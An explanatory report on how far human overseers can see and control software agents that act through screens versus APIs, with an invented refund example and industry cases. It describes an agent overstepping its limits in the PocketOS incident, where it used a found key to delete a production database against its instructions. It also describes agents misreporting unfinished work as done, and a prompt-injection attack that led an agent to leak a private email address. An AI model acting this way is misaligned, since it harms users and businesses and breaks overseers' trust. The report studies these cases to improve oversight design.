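# What human overseers can see of software agents as they move from screens to machine interfaces

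## How software agents act and what records they leave

A software agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. Companies and individuals use agents to fill in forms, update customer records, edit spreadsheets and write code. To do these jobs, an agent has to operate other software, which it can do in two broad ways. It can use a screen-based interface, also called a graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of windows, pages, buttons and forms designed for people. Or it can use a machine-native interface, which is any interface designed for other programs. Machine-native interfaces are often faster and cheaper for an agent to use. They also change what the people responsible for an agent can see of its work, and whether they see it early enough to step in.

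An agent's overseers include the user who set the task, an administrator at the user's organisation, the operator of the service on which the agent acts, and sometimes an investigator who arrives after something has gone wrong.

### The loop and its records

An agent works in a cycle. It observes the state of some software, chooses an action and takes it, then observes the result. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes this cycle for Operator, the company's first agent for doing tasks on the web. A screenshot goes into the model's context, the text and images it works from. The model reasons about the screenshot, taking into account earlier screenshots and actions, then clicks, scrolls or types. The cycle repeats until the model decides that the task is complete or that it needs input from the user.

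Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, distinguish the model from the environment in which it acts, the person or institution that delegates the task, and the harness, which is the software around the model. The harness gives the model a set of actions, returns the results, holds the passwords and keys, and enforces any limits. Because the harness carries out the actions the model proposes, it is the natural place to record each step. This record, called the trace, contains the agent's calls, their results and the model's own commentary.

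The software that the agent acts on keeps a separate record, called the service log. If the agent works on a display, a person can also watch it there, but this screen view is lost unless someone saves images of it.

### Four routes to one refund

An invented example shows how these records differ. A customer of an online shop presses the order button twice, and the shop charges her $38 for each of two orders, 4471 and 4472. Dana, who works in customer support, tells a software agent to cancel the duplicate order and refund the customer.

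The agent can work from screenshots with a virtual mouse and keyboard, in which case it is called a computer-use agent. It receives a screenshot of the shop's order page, estimates where the search box is, clicks there and types the customer's name. It then receives another screenshot and continues in this way through the cancel button, the refund form and the confirmation. The steps in its trace can contain very little information. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a report from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, includes a sample task in which the agent must put a total into a spreadsheet cell. The agent's actions are a click at coordinates (210, 237), the keystrokes "200" and Enter, and a call that ends the task. Only the matching screenshot shows which cell was clicked. As Zhu and Cai point out, the meaning of a click also depends on timing, window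 layout, passing notifications and application states that screenshots don't show. In the shop, a click on the same spot might confirm the refund or close a pop-up.

Browsers also turn a web page's underlying structure into an accessibility tree, a labelled list of the page's headings, fields and buttons that blind users' screen readers rely on. An agent can use this list to press "Cancel order 4472" without finding the button in an image. This works only where the page has such a structure. Office for the web, which Artificial Analysis used for its tests, draws much of its interface as pixels on a canvas, so a program cannot read the spreadsheet grid from the page source.

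Instead of using the page, the agent can send the shop's software a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its inputs. It might send `cancel_order` with the number 4472, then `refund_payment` with the same number and the amount. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the two routes using the example of adding a one-hour meeting to a calendar at four o'clock on 8 March. An agent using the screen opens the calendar, finds the day, fills in the fields and clicks to save, while an agent using the machine interface makes one call.

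Software agents can call other programs in several ways. An application programming interface (API) is a set of named operations that one program can ask another to perform. The harness describes these operations in the model's prompt so that the model can pick one. A command line is a text interface for operating software with typed commands. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for software to describe its operations to AI models and let them call those operations, so developers don't have to write a separate connection for each pairing of model and service.

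Finally, the agent can write a program that makes the calls. For Dana's request, the program would fetch the customer's orders, look for two with the same contents a few minutes apart, cancel the later one and refund it. With a small change, it would do the same for every customer who ordered twice that day.

The three records of the refund might then look like this. The entries belong to the illustration, and real products vary.

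| Route | On a screen | In the trace | In the service log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots, mouse and keyboard | The order page, with the pointer moving through the cancel and refund forms | Some thirty screenshots, with clicks by coordinates, keystrokes and commentary | Dana's account cancelled order 4472 and refunded 38 dollars |
| Structure of the page | The same forms filling up, if the browser window is visible | The labels of the buttons and fields, and the text that the agent entered | The same two entries under Dana's account |
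| API, command line or MCP | No change on the order page until someone reloads it; perhaps a line in the agent's chat window | A few tool calls with order number, amount and the status that came back | The calls, the key that authorised them, their inputs and results |
| A program that the agent wrote | A short summary at the end | The text of the program and whatever it printed | Each call that the program made |

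When the agent works through the shop's pages under Dana's login, the log may contain nothing that separates her clicks from the agent's. Giving the agent its own key would make them distinguishable. Dana's instruction and the agent's reason for cancelling 4472 and keeping 4471 appear only in the trace. When the agent uses a program, the service log can be much fuller than the trace. If the program cancels and refunds 200 orders and then prints "done", the trace contains only the program and that word, while the shop's log contains at least 400 calls.

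In practice, some systems combine structured calls with screen control. Zhang and colleagues describe vendors who wrap an old screen-only application in a function such as `GenerateReport(startDate, endDate)`, so that a single call triggers a series of clicks in the application. Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use structured calls where good ones exist and the screen elsewhere, with the same rules and record-keeping for both. Otherwise, agents could bypass the controls by using the screen. If the shop's API refused refunds above 50 dollars but its web page did not, an agent that switched to the page would avoid the limit, quite possibly without intending to.

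### How both routes became practical

Programs have called one another's APIs for decades, but AI models lacked a common way to find out which operations a piece of software offers. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024) said a new standard was needed because every new data source required its own custom connection. Willison's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explained the first version on the same day. The Claude desktop app started "servers", small programs on the user's computer, and exchanged messages with them in JSON-RPC, a plain format for asking another program to do something. Each server presented a list of its tools, which the model could then call.

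A July 2026 revision of MCP tightened authorisation and let a server ask for more input or a confirmation during a request. The user's own application then passes the question to the user. MCP is widely used, but, as Zhu and Cai stress, it does not establish that a server is trustworthy, or that a task with the status "completed" has left things as the user wanted them.

Agents that operate screens started out much weaker. In the first results on OSWorld, a test of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications, the best agent scored below 12.2%, while people scored 72.4%. When OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025, the model behind it scored 38.1%, beating the previous record of 22.0%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for the current edition of the test, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% in August 2026, using only the screen,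 and the best agent of any design at 90.2%.

Those tasks are short, taking a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) introduced 108 longer workflows, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim that requires the agent to follow a tutorial, read receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives halfway through. The benchmark has a strict score, which counts only workflows the agent completes in full, and a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Each workflow has 27 checkpoints on average. The best agent at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% on the strict measure and 54.8% on the partial one.

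Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, lists partial-credit scores on the offline tasks of version 2.1: 89.3% for that model, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Partial scores overstate an agent's usefulness if the user needs the whole job done. Vellum, a software vendor, cites Anthropic's launch figures for the slightly older Fable 5.1, which scored 77.9% with partial credit on version 2.0 but finished 41.7% of workflows in full. The gap has nearly closed on routine office work, where the best models in Artificial Analysis's tests score 98% on 52 tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint using only screenshots.

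Agents can now use screens well enough that they no longer have to avoid them. Where an agent could use either a screen or a machine interface, the choice now depends largely on cost and convenience, and rarely on what an overseer can see. The same models did the same office tasks with code tools for between a third and a half of the price of using the screen.

### What observability means

Observability is how far an overseer can tell, from the available views and records, what an agent did, what it acted on, and what effect it had. Two of the works already mentioned nearly contradict each other on how observable API use is. Zhang and colleagues rate agents that use APIs as less transparent than agents that use the screen, because users typically see the outcome of API calls but not the operations behind it, while an agent on the screen shows each click and entry as it happens. Zhu and Cai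 call APIs "the most legible action interface available to an agent", because a service can identify the caller, check the inputs and record the request.

Neither work measured what people notice. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, since Zhang and colleagues have a user in mind who watches the work, and Zhu and Cai are thinking of a service that checks and stores it. It helps to split observability into four questions, because a system can do well on one of them and badly on the next:

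- Does a record exist?
- Can a person understand it?
- Does anyone look at it?
- Can that person still act?

The final result of a task doesn't show everything the agent did along the way. Suppose that the agent first cancelled order 4471, noticed the mistake and reinstated it before cancelling 4472. The order page would look as Dana expected, but the customer would have received two puzzling emails. Benchmarks that check only the end state miss such errors too. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) used 67,000 human annotations to help break more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and find where agents go wrong. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this method and 83.4% on the ordinary OSWorld. The step-by-step analysis also distinguished kinds of failure that a pass or fail mark does not, such as misplaced clicks and actions unrelated to the subgoal.

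A complete record can still be hard to understand. Hardly anyone could follow a list of coordinates without pictures of the screen. A tool call is far easier to read, but only someone who knows which order was the duplicate can tell whether a call to refund order 4471 should have been for order 4472. Zhu and Cai add that a series of calls, each of them permitted, can have a combined result that no one would have permitted. An overseer who reads such a record line by line may find nothing wrong.

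Whether anyone reviews an agent's record depends partly on its length. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per workflow in *OSWorld 2.0*, compared with about 30 steps for the older tasks. Watching live is hardly easier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations for the same benchmark in which the model took roughly 40 minutes per task, down from 75 minutes for its predecessor.

Many users will read the agent's closing message and little else. Artificial Analysis found 400 attempts in which the agent finished its office task but lost points. In 349 of them, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Most of the lost points came from values that the model had misread on the screen. The agents worked from screenshots throughout, so a patient reviewer could have checked the values against them, but the closing message gave no reason to do so.

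Delay can also make an agent's actions harder to undo. Dana can reinstate a cancelled order only until the warehouse gives the items to someone else, and she may find it much harder to recover a refund once it has reached the customer's card. Some operations take effect again each time an agent repeats the call. If the agent sends the refund, receives no answer and tries again, the customer may get two refunds totalling 76 dollars, which a perfect log would record but not prevent.

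The usual remedy is an approval prompt, which requires a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI trained the model behind Operator to ask before it submitted an order or sent an email. On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator also required the user to supervise actively, which OpenAI called watch mode. But prompts can come too often, use terms the user does not understand, or arrive after the important decision has been made. Zhu and Cai also warn that people fall into the habit of approving them.

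The answers also depend on who is asking. Dana can see the order page or the chat window, and can perhaps open the trace. Her company's administrator may be able to search the traces of all the support staff's agents, if the agent's maker stores and shares them. The firm that runs the order system has the service log but not Dana's instruction. An investigator who takes up a complaint three months later needs both the trace and the service log, if they were kept, and has to match them by time and account.

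The customer oversees nothing and has none of these records, although it is her money. Zhu and Cai distinguish people in her position from those who delegate to an agent or operate one, and hold that they need notice and a way to contest what happened.

Some software designers expect agents to normally use software through machine-native interfaces. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* that developers should build software mainly as operations for agents to call, with screens often becoming secondary interfaces for supervision, debugging and exceptions. Some people think this change would weaken oversight, because people lose sight of an agent once its work no longer appears on a screen they can follow. Others think overseers can learn more from named operations with explicit inputs than from any series of clicks. Still others doubt that the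 interface makes much difference, since overseers may read neither kind of record and an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do through either interface.

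## The case that people lose sight of agents that leave the screen

An overseer can look at the same windows and pages as an agent that works through an application's screens, but has no such shared view when an agent calls an API. In *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, a survey of agents that operate screens, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) describe the actions of these agents as "inherently more observable and interpretable to users". They write that the work of API agents can be "less visible and harder to debug for end users".

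The survey offers no user study to support its claim. Most of the people who wrote it work at Microsoft, and several also wrote the comparison of API and screen agents described earlier. The two papers therefore amount to one expert opinion, though there are good reasons for it.

### What a shared screen offers

Dana, the support worker with the duplicate order, uses the shop's order page every day, so she can notice without any training that the agent has opened the wrong customer's account. She could probably also read a tool call with an order number in it. An error message from the API would be harder to read, and a forty-line program harder still. She might also have to open a separate trace to find either one.

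The order page also shows Dana information that nobody asked for. Suppose the customer meant to order twice, and order 4472 has a note saying the second order is for her sister. The note appears near the cancel button, where Dana might see it even if the agent ignores it. An agent that calls `cancel_order` with the number 4472 may never fetch the note. The trace then won't contain it, and Dana could read every line without learning that anything was wrong.

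Speed also makes agents harder to supervise once they leave the screen. An agent on the screen works one click at a time, which gives a person some time to object, but a program can cancel 200 orders before anyone has read its first line. *Affora* (2026), a design system for interfaces that both people and agents use, assumes that machine actions may come faster than people can follow them. It concludes that supervision cannot depend only on reading a trace, and that the interface should state plainly the work's current condition, its progress and how to recover from a mistake. This supports building good shared interfaces, though *Affora* tested its designs on machine readers and not on people.

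Screens also carry protections that designers added for human users, such as warnings, confirmation boxes and undo buttons. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places these in a long tradition of interface design. According to one approach in that tradition, direct manipulation, software should keep its objects in view, let people act in small reversible steps and show the effect of each step at once. Designers meant this to help the person doing the work, but it also helps someone watching, for much the same reasons.

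Liu and colleagues argue that interfaces should stay human-centred because agents in most applications are there to assist people, who should still be able to understand the workflow, supervise the agent and intervene. They also tried to show that this need not make agents less effective. They built pairs of interfaces with the same functions. One version followed standard usability rules, and the other added clearly visible states, stable layouts, explicit controls for going forward and back, and step-by-step instructions to help agents. With all the additions in place, one agent's success rate rose from 13% to 59% and another's from 21% to 61%. People who compared screenshots of the two versions mostly rated them equal.

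If screens can become that much easier for agents to use, companies have less reason to abandon them. But the gains come from fairly small models, on tasks the researchers designed around the parts of the interface they had changed. Leading agents in everyday software have less room to improve. The human reviewers judged looks and ease of use, and nobody tested whether they could catch an agent's mistake.

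The same work points to a limit on how far people and agents share a screen. An agent that works from screenshots can miss a message that fades after two seconds, or a hint that appears only when the pointer rests on a button. Dana, watching live, might assume the agent has read a warning that its screenshots missed.

Some researchers see the interface as a place to govern agents as well as watch them. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) collects designs that show the agent's plan and actions, let the user edit the plan before work begins, or let the user interrupt partway through. Most of these useful controls would work just as well in a chat window beside an agent that uses APIs, but a chat window cannot easily show the rest of the order page.

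### Live watching and its decline

OpenAI designed Operator, the web agent it released in January 2025, on the assumption that a person would be watching. The agent used a browser on a remote computer, and OpenAI promised in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that users could take control of this browser at any point. Operator was also supposed to hand over control when a site required a password or payment details. In this takeover mode, it took no screenshots of what the user entered, which protected the user's private information but left a gap in the trace.

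On sensitive sites, Operator used a watch mode that paused the task if the user became inactive or moved to another page, and the user could resume it after coming back. This ensured that somebody was present but could not ensure that they were paying attention.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for the launch, gives some idea of what a watcher might have had to catch. OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe:

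- an email to the wrong recipient;
- two cases in which the agent wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk;
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date;
- a food delivery order with the wrong item.

OpenAI dealt with such errors mainly by having the model ask for confirmation, which it estimated cut the risk by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it. The company gave no comparable figure for watch mode, so its launch documents do not show how much live watching added. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) later studied when people wanted to step in and how much effort it took, using a similar set-up in which they could observe, approve or veto an agent's steps on deceptive pages.

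In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into a broader product, ChatGPT agent, which could also use a command line and connect to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes different safeguards for the browser and the command line. Watch mode required the user to watch only when the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account. For the command line, OpenAI instead limited network access, allowing little more than downloads of images and certain datasets. This limit was arguably the stronger protection, since it worked whether or not anyone was watching, but it was possible only because the agent could do so little through the command line.

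OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose cloud browser is designed for people who are not watching. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task can continue after the user closes the computer. It pauses when it needs a sign-in, more information or permission for a consequential step such as a payment. To take over, the user can ask for a link to the live browser. OpenAI advises users to prefer a connected app where one can do the job, but ChatGPT decides whether to use the app or the browser, so the user may not know in advance whether there will be a screen to look at.

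Users who want to supervise agents more closely still can. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a browser in which the user and ChatGPT see the same page, and the user can mark the parts that need changing. In OpenAI's Atlas browser, the agent pauses on certain sensitive sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching.

Google offers a similar mixture. 9to5Google (2026) described auto browse, a feature that lets the Gemini model operate the Chrome browser. The tab in use had a glowing border, a side panel listed each step, and the user could select "Take over task" at any time. The user had to press the final button to buy or post something, but could visit other sites in the meantime. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* now describes a remote browser that keeps working after the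 user closes the device. For scheduled tasks, Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* warns that users who are offline may be unable to stop an unintended action.

Users are losing sight of these agents even though all of them still use screens, which counts against the view that the interface is to blame. People hand work to an agent so that they can do something else, and few will watch an agent for 40 minutes to check that it clicks the right boxes. Being able to watch on a screen is still valuable, but the products no longer depend on users doing so.

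A machine-native call can also happen in the user's view. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a feature based on WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets a website offer named operations to an agent on the user's open page. An arrow in the address bar turns blue while ChatGPT is using one of these tools, the conversation lists the activity in order, and the user can review changes on the live page as they happen. However, OpenAI warns that the tools may offer functions that the page itself lacks. The page may not show any sign of a call to one of those functions.

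### The PocketOS deletion

An incident in April 2026 has become the best-known example of an agent doing damage away from the screen. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with Railway, a company that hosts software and databases. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups stored beside it. The database held the live data that PocketOS's customers depended on.

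The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate area for testing changes, when it found a mismatched credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It looked for a key to Railway's API and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created this key to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The agent sent a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. Railway's software required no confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the production data. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

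The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. The newest backup that PocketOS could find was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

He also asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken its instructions about destructive commands. Crane calls this a confession, but it is safer to treat it as text the model produced on request after the event, which may not match what led to the call.

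Much of this account comes from Crane alone, including the nine seconds, the original task, the agent's instructions, its later explanation and the effects on customers. Railway has confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found a key on the customer's machine and used it to delete a production volume. The API carried out the request at once, with no way to undo it. On the dashboard, the web page where people manage their Railway accounts, the same deletion would have waited for 48 hours.

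Crane wrote that Railway gave every key full powers, whereas Abdelwahab lists several narrower types that customers could have chosen. Abdelwahab concedes, however, that the right choice was not obvious to customers creating a key and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

Eleven days earlier, another customer had run into the same difference between the API and the dashboard, apparently without using an agent. In *Postgress volume lost*, a post on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the API. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent, as the API documentation stated. The 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard, for which Railway would also have emailed the customer a link to restore the data. The employee wrote that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately".

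PocketOS got its data back two days after losing it, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Most of that time seems to have been spent reaching the right person. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, a report for ABC News, Leib (2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable on the dashboard, so anyone relying on the dashboard that weekend would have thought the loss was worse than it was.

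Cooper told ABC News that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an old entry point to the API that lacked the delay. Railway's staff already knew about this gap and had explained it to a customer earlier the same month. The company fixed it quickly once the case became famous. Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that deletions through the API would now wait 48 hours, just like those on the dashboard, and Abdelwahab added that the company had also delayed the deletion of backups.

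### What a watcher could have done

Railway added the missing delay to its API within days, and did not need a screen to do so. The PocketOS case is therefore weak evidence that machine-native interfaces are dangerous in themselves. It shows that this one lacked a protection its makers already considered necessary elsewhere.

The incident is even weaker evidence that live watching helps. To stop the deletion, a person would have had to watch the right window, read the command, recognise that the volume held production data and interrupt the agent, all within nine seconds. A watcher might have had a better chance a little earlier, when the agent began searching unrelated files for a key. Crane does not say how long that search took or whether anyone could see it at the time.

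An approval prompt before the command would have had a better chance of stopping it. Crane does not say in his post whether he had set Cursor to ask before running commands. The Daily WTF, a website about software failures, argues that Cursor requires approval for every call to an outside company's MCP tools unless the user exempts them, and accuses PocketOS of turning its protections off. But the agent made this call with a typed command, not an MCP tool, so the criticism may concern the wrong setting.

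Sending the agent through the dashboard would not have guaranteed a better decision either. An agent that has decided to delete a volume can click "confirm" as easily as it can send a request. Crane seems to recognise this, since he asks for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. The dashboard's more useful protections were the 48-hour wait and the email with the restoration link. Both would have worked with nobody at the screen on Friday afternoon, if somebody had read the email by Sunday.

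The remaining part of the case concerns where companies put their safeguards. For decades they have built warnings, delays and undo steps into the pages people click through, because people were likely to make mistakes there. They gave programs a more direct route because they assumed a developer had thought about each command in advance. Abdelwahab says that Railway designs the surfaces people use to make destructive actions hard to do by accident, while agents tend to work through the API and MCP. On the dashboard, for instance, customers can review a batch of changes before any takes effect. An agent with a key could skip these safeguards, and Crane had no warning that the protections he was used to did not cover it. He told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop".

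The loss of safeguards is hard for an overseer to manage because nothing signals it. The account, the operation's name and the data are all the same, so an overseer would naturally assume that the rules are too. A safeguard can also exist only in the API, as with the shop whose API refused large refunds that its web page allowed. In both cases the remedy is to put the safeguard in the service itself, as Railway did for deletions, so that it applies however the request arrives.

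In one case, Railway treats agents differently from people. Its command-line program refuses to delete a file from a volume when an AI agent gives the command, so a human has to run it. Railway's documentation lists no such refusal for deleting an entire volume, although that command has an option for a security code and another for skipping the confirmation. The rule also has no effect on requests sent straight to the API, such as the PocketOS agent's. For those requests, the customer's protection is the 48-hour delay, which helps only if someone notices the deletion in time.

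## The case that structured calls show overseers more than a screen does

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for giving Claude models a mouse and keyboard, includes the example of a `left_click` at [512, 742]. A trace entry like this means very little without the matching screenshot. People who favour machine-native interfaces consider this the more serious loss of visibility. A screen is clear to someone watching it at the time, but an investigator who opens the log three months later can still make sense of a tool call.

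Zhu and Cai call APIs the most legible interface for agents, but add that APIs cover less software than screens do.

### The same refund as calls and as clicks

Suppose Dana's agent cancels order 4472 and refunds the customer through the shop's API. The calls might look like this, with fields loosely based on Shopify's *orderCancel*, the documentation for a real operation of this kind:

```
cancel_order(order=4472, restock=true, notify_customer=true,
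             staff_note="Duplicate of 4471")
refund_payment(order=4472, amount=38.00)
```

If the agent used the order page, the same work might leave this list in the trace:

```
left_click [1184, 312]
left_click [702, 455]
left_click [702, 498]
left_click [655, 560]
type "Duplicate of 4471"
left_click [871, 690]
left_click [1184, 356]
left_click [655, 520]
type "38.00"
left_click [871, 640]
```

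| Detail | In the calls | In the clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | `cancel_order`, then `refund_payment` | Eight left clicks and two pieces of typed text |
| Order | 4472, in both calls | Missing; it was whichever order was open |
| Amount | 38.00 | "38.00", with no sign of which field it went into |
| Whether the items go back into stock | `restock=true` | A click that either ticked a box or cleared it |
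| Whether the customer gets an email | `notify_customer=true` | Another such click |
| Reason | "Duplicate of 4471" | The same words |
| Result | A status or an error from the shop | Perhaps only "OK", meaning that the harness carried out the click |

The only order number in the list of clicks is 4471, the order that the agent did not change, so an administrator who searched the trace for 4472 would find nothing. Typed text is also ambiguous, because it goes to whatever the agent last selected. "Duplicate of 4471" could be a private note to staff or part of a message to the customer.

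Structured calls can also leave out the outcome of an action. Shopify's example response to a cancellation contains no errors, but it shows that the job is not yet done, because the cancellation runs in the background. An overseer could conclude from it that Shopify accepted the request, but would have to look elsewhere to find out whether the order was cancelled.

Saved screenshots show most of what a record of clicks leaves out, but a reviewer has to open them one at a time and match each to the right action. The screenshots may also be out of date. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examined 335 failures in software that lets agents operate screens. In 88, the agent was working from a screenshot or other evidence that no longer matched the live screen. One desktop agent's tool always reported a display of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the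 real size, so a reviewer could not rely on its coordinates.

Calls are much easier to process in bulk. With a simple filter, the administrator could list every refund above 100 dollars that agents made last month, or every order that an agent refunded twice. She could also replay the calls on a test copy of the shop to see what they do. Replayed clicks would start missing their buttons once the shop changed its page layout.

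Developers can make clicks more informative. In *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026), agents are instructed to describe each action in words, such as "Click the Save button". Playwright, a tool for controlling browsers, uses the page's accessibility tree instead of coordinates. *Tactile* (2026) does something similar for desktop software, and keeps evidence of what the agent observed, selected and did, and whether the action worked.

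An agent's own description of an action is weaker evidence than the name of the operation it calls, because the software does not act on the description. Glama's *browser_click*, a directory entry for Playwright's click tool, lists an optional field for a human-readable description "used to obtain permission" and a separate field for the element to click. If the agent described the wrong button, a person could approve a click on one button while the software clicked another.

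### What a logged-in agent can do

An agent that works in Dana's browser uses her login, so it can normally open any page and press any button on the shop's website that she can. If Dana can export the customer list, the agent can too, even if she asked it only to handle a refund.

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attack on OpenAI's Operator. A user asks the agent to look into a problem reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The attacker has hidden instructions in the report, telling the agent to fetch the user's private email address from another site, Hacker News, and send it to the attacker. The user is logged in to Hacker News, so the agent can get the address without a password.

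Such actions are hard to prevent by restricting clicks. Meng and colleagues give the example of a rule that an agent may spend no more than 50 dollars on an Amazon order. Nobody could write this rule as a list of permitted coordinates, because what a click does depends on the page. Blocking a whole type of action did not work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

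A December 2025 essay, *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers*, gives a more everyday example. A user wants an agent to draft an email but not send it. In an email application, the agent can reach the send button, so the user has to trust it not to press it. If an API separates drafting from sending, the user can give the agent access only to drafting. The essay adds that an agent working through the screen can read anything else visible there, including private messages and notifications.

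Companies can also limit screen sessions, for instance by giving the agent its own login with fewer rights, but only as far as the service's roles allow. If the shop's software has one role for all support staff, the agent gets all of that role's rights.

### Setting limits before the agent acts

With an API, the overseer can instead give the agent a key with only the permissions it needs. Permissions are sometimes broader than their names suggest. GoDaddy's *cancelOrder*, the documentation for another shop system, lists separate permissions for creating, updating, cancelling and completing orders, but the system accepts any one of the four for a cancellation. A company that gave its agent permission only to create orders might not realise that the agent could also cancel them.

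The service can also check the circumstances of a call. GoDaddy's system cancels only open orders unless the caller adds `force: true`. An overseer can easily set up software to block every call that contains this parameter, or to send it to a person for approval.

Limits on amounts work in a similar way. *Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), shows a rule that lets only a user called John process refunds, and only below 500 dollars. The system blocks anything that no rule permits. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the check happens outside the agent's own code, so nothing the agent says can override the limit. One of AWS's sample tests sends a refund request for 750 dollars, which the rule should reject.

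Another advantage of written rules is that people can inspect them. The AWS page describes its example as a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule requires an amount below 500, so it would reject a refund of exactly $500. A careful reader can find this mistake in the one-line condition. A more serious problem is that the rule applies to each request separately, so an agent could make ten $499 refunds without breaking it, unless the shop kept a running total elsewhere.

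Structured calls should also make approval prompts easier to answer. Dana can judge a $38 refund on order 4472 more easily than a click at [871, 690]. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP standard that covers tool calls, recommends that applications show users the inputs before sending a call. Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm an agent's screen actions to ask before each one, because the model can return several actions in one turn and complete a multistep operation.

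The MCP standard also requires servers to check the inputs they receive. How much these checks catch depends on the schema, the formal description of what each input may contain. *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026) examined 721,320 inputs in 2,501 published API descriptions. Only 15.2% of the inputs had any constraint that a machine could check. In 40.1% of the descriptions, at least one constraint appeared in the written explanation but not in the schema.

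An API may not report an error when an agent breaks a rule that exists only in prose. Suppose the shop's software expects the order status "cancelled", and Dana's agent searches for "canceled". The API might return an empty list, and the agent might tell Dana that the customer has no cancelled orders. To see how often this happens, Li and Guo sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 companies. The services returned a proper error in all 111 cases where the broken constraint was machine-checkable, but failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where it was only in prose.

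AI models detected the silent failure in only 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did. Adding the permitted words to the schema reduced failures from 88 out of 88 to none out of 89. Li and Guo both have positions at Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the services, and have an interest in better schemas. But the fix takes one line, and others can easily test it.

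An overseer can learn more from a trial run, in which the software works out the effects of a request without carrying it out. Before Dana's agent refunded every duplicate order of the day, a trial run could list the 200 orders and the total cost. Dana would have a good chance of noticing a customer listed six times. Many APIs don't offer trial runs. Shopify's cancellation operation doesn't, although its documentation warns that a cancelled order cannot be restored. Some screens do offer them, such as the Railway dashboard, which lets users review pending changes.

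*Gecko* (2026) lets agents try out their tool calls in a simulated environment and use the feedback to improve them. The researchers looked at 47 tasks that an agent failed without the simulation and completed with it. In the longer tasks, the feedback most often corrected incomplete plans, wrong tool choices or wrong inputs. A person could use the same simulated results to decide whether to let the agent go ahead.

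### Proposals for software built for agents

Several recent proposals would make these controls a standard part of software. In a March 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues propose making screens secondary and define an "agent interface" as one with structured inputs, explicit meanings and predictable execution. Each operation would come with a contract listing its permitted inputs, its side effects and the ways it can fail. For `cancel_order`, the contract might state that the customer receives an email, the items return to stock and nobody can reverse the cancellation. An overseer could read this before giving an agent access.

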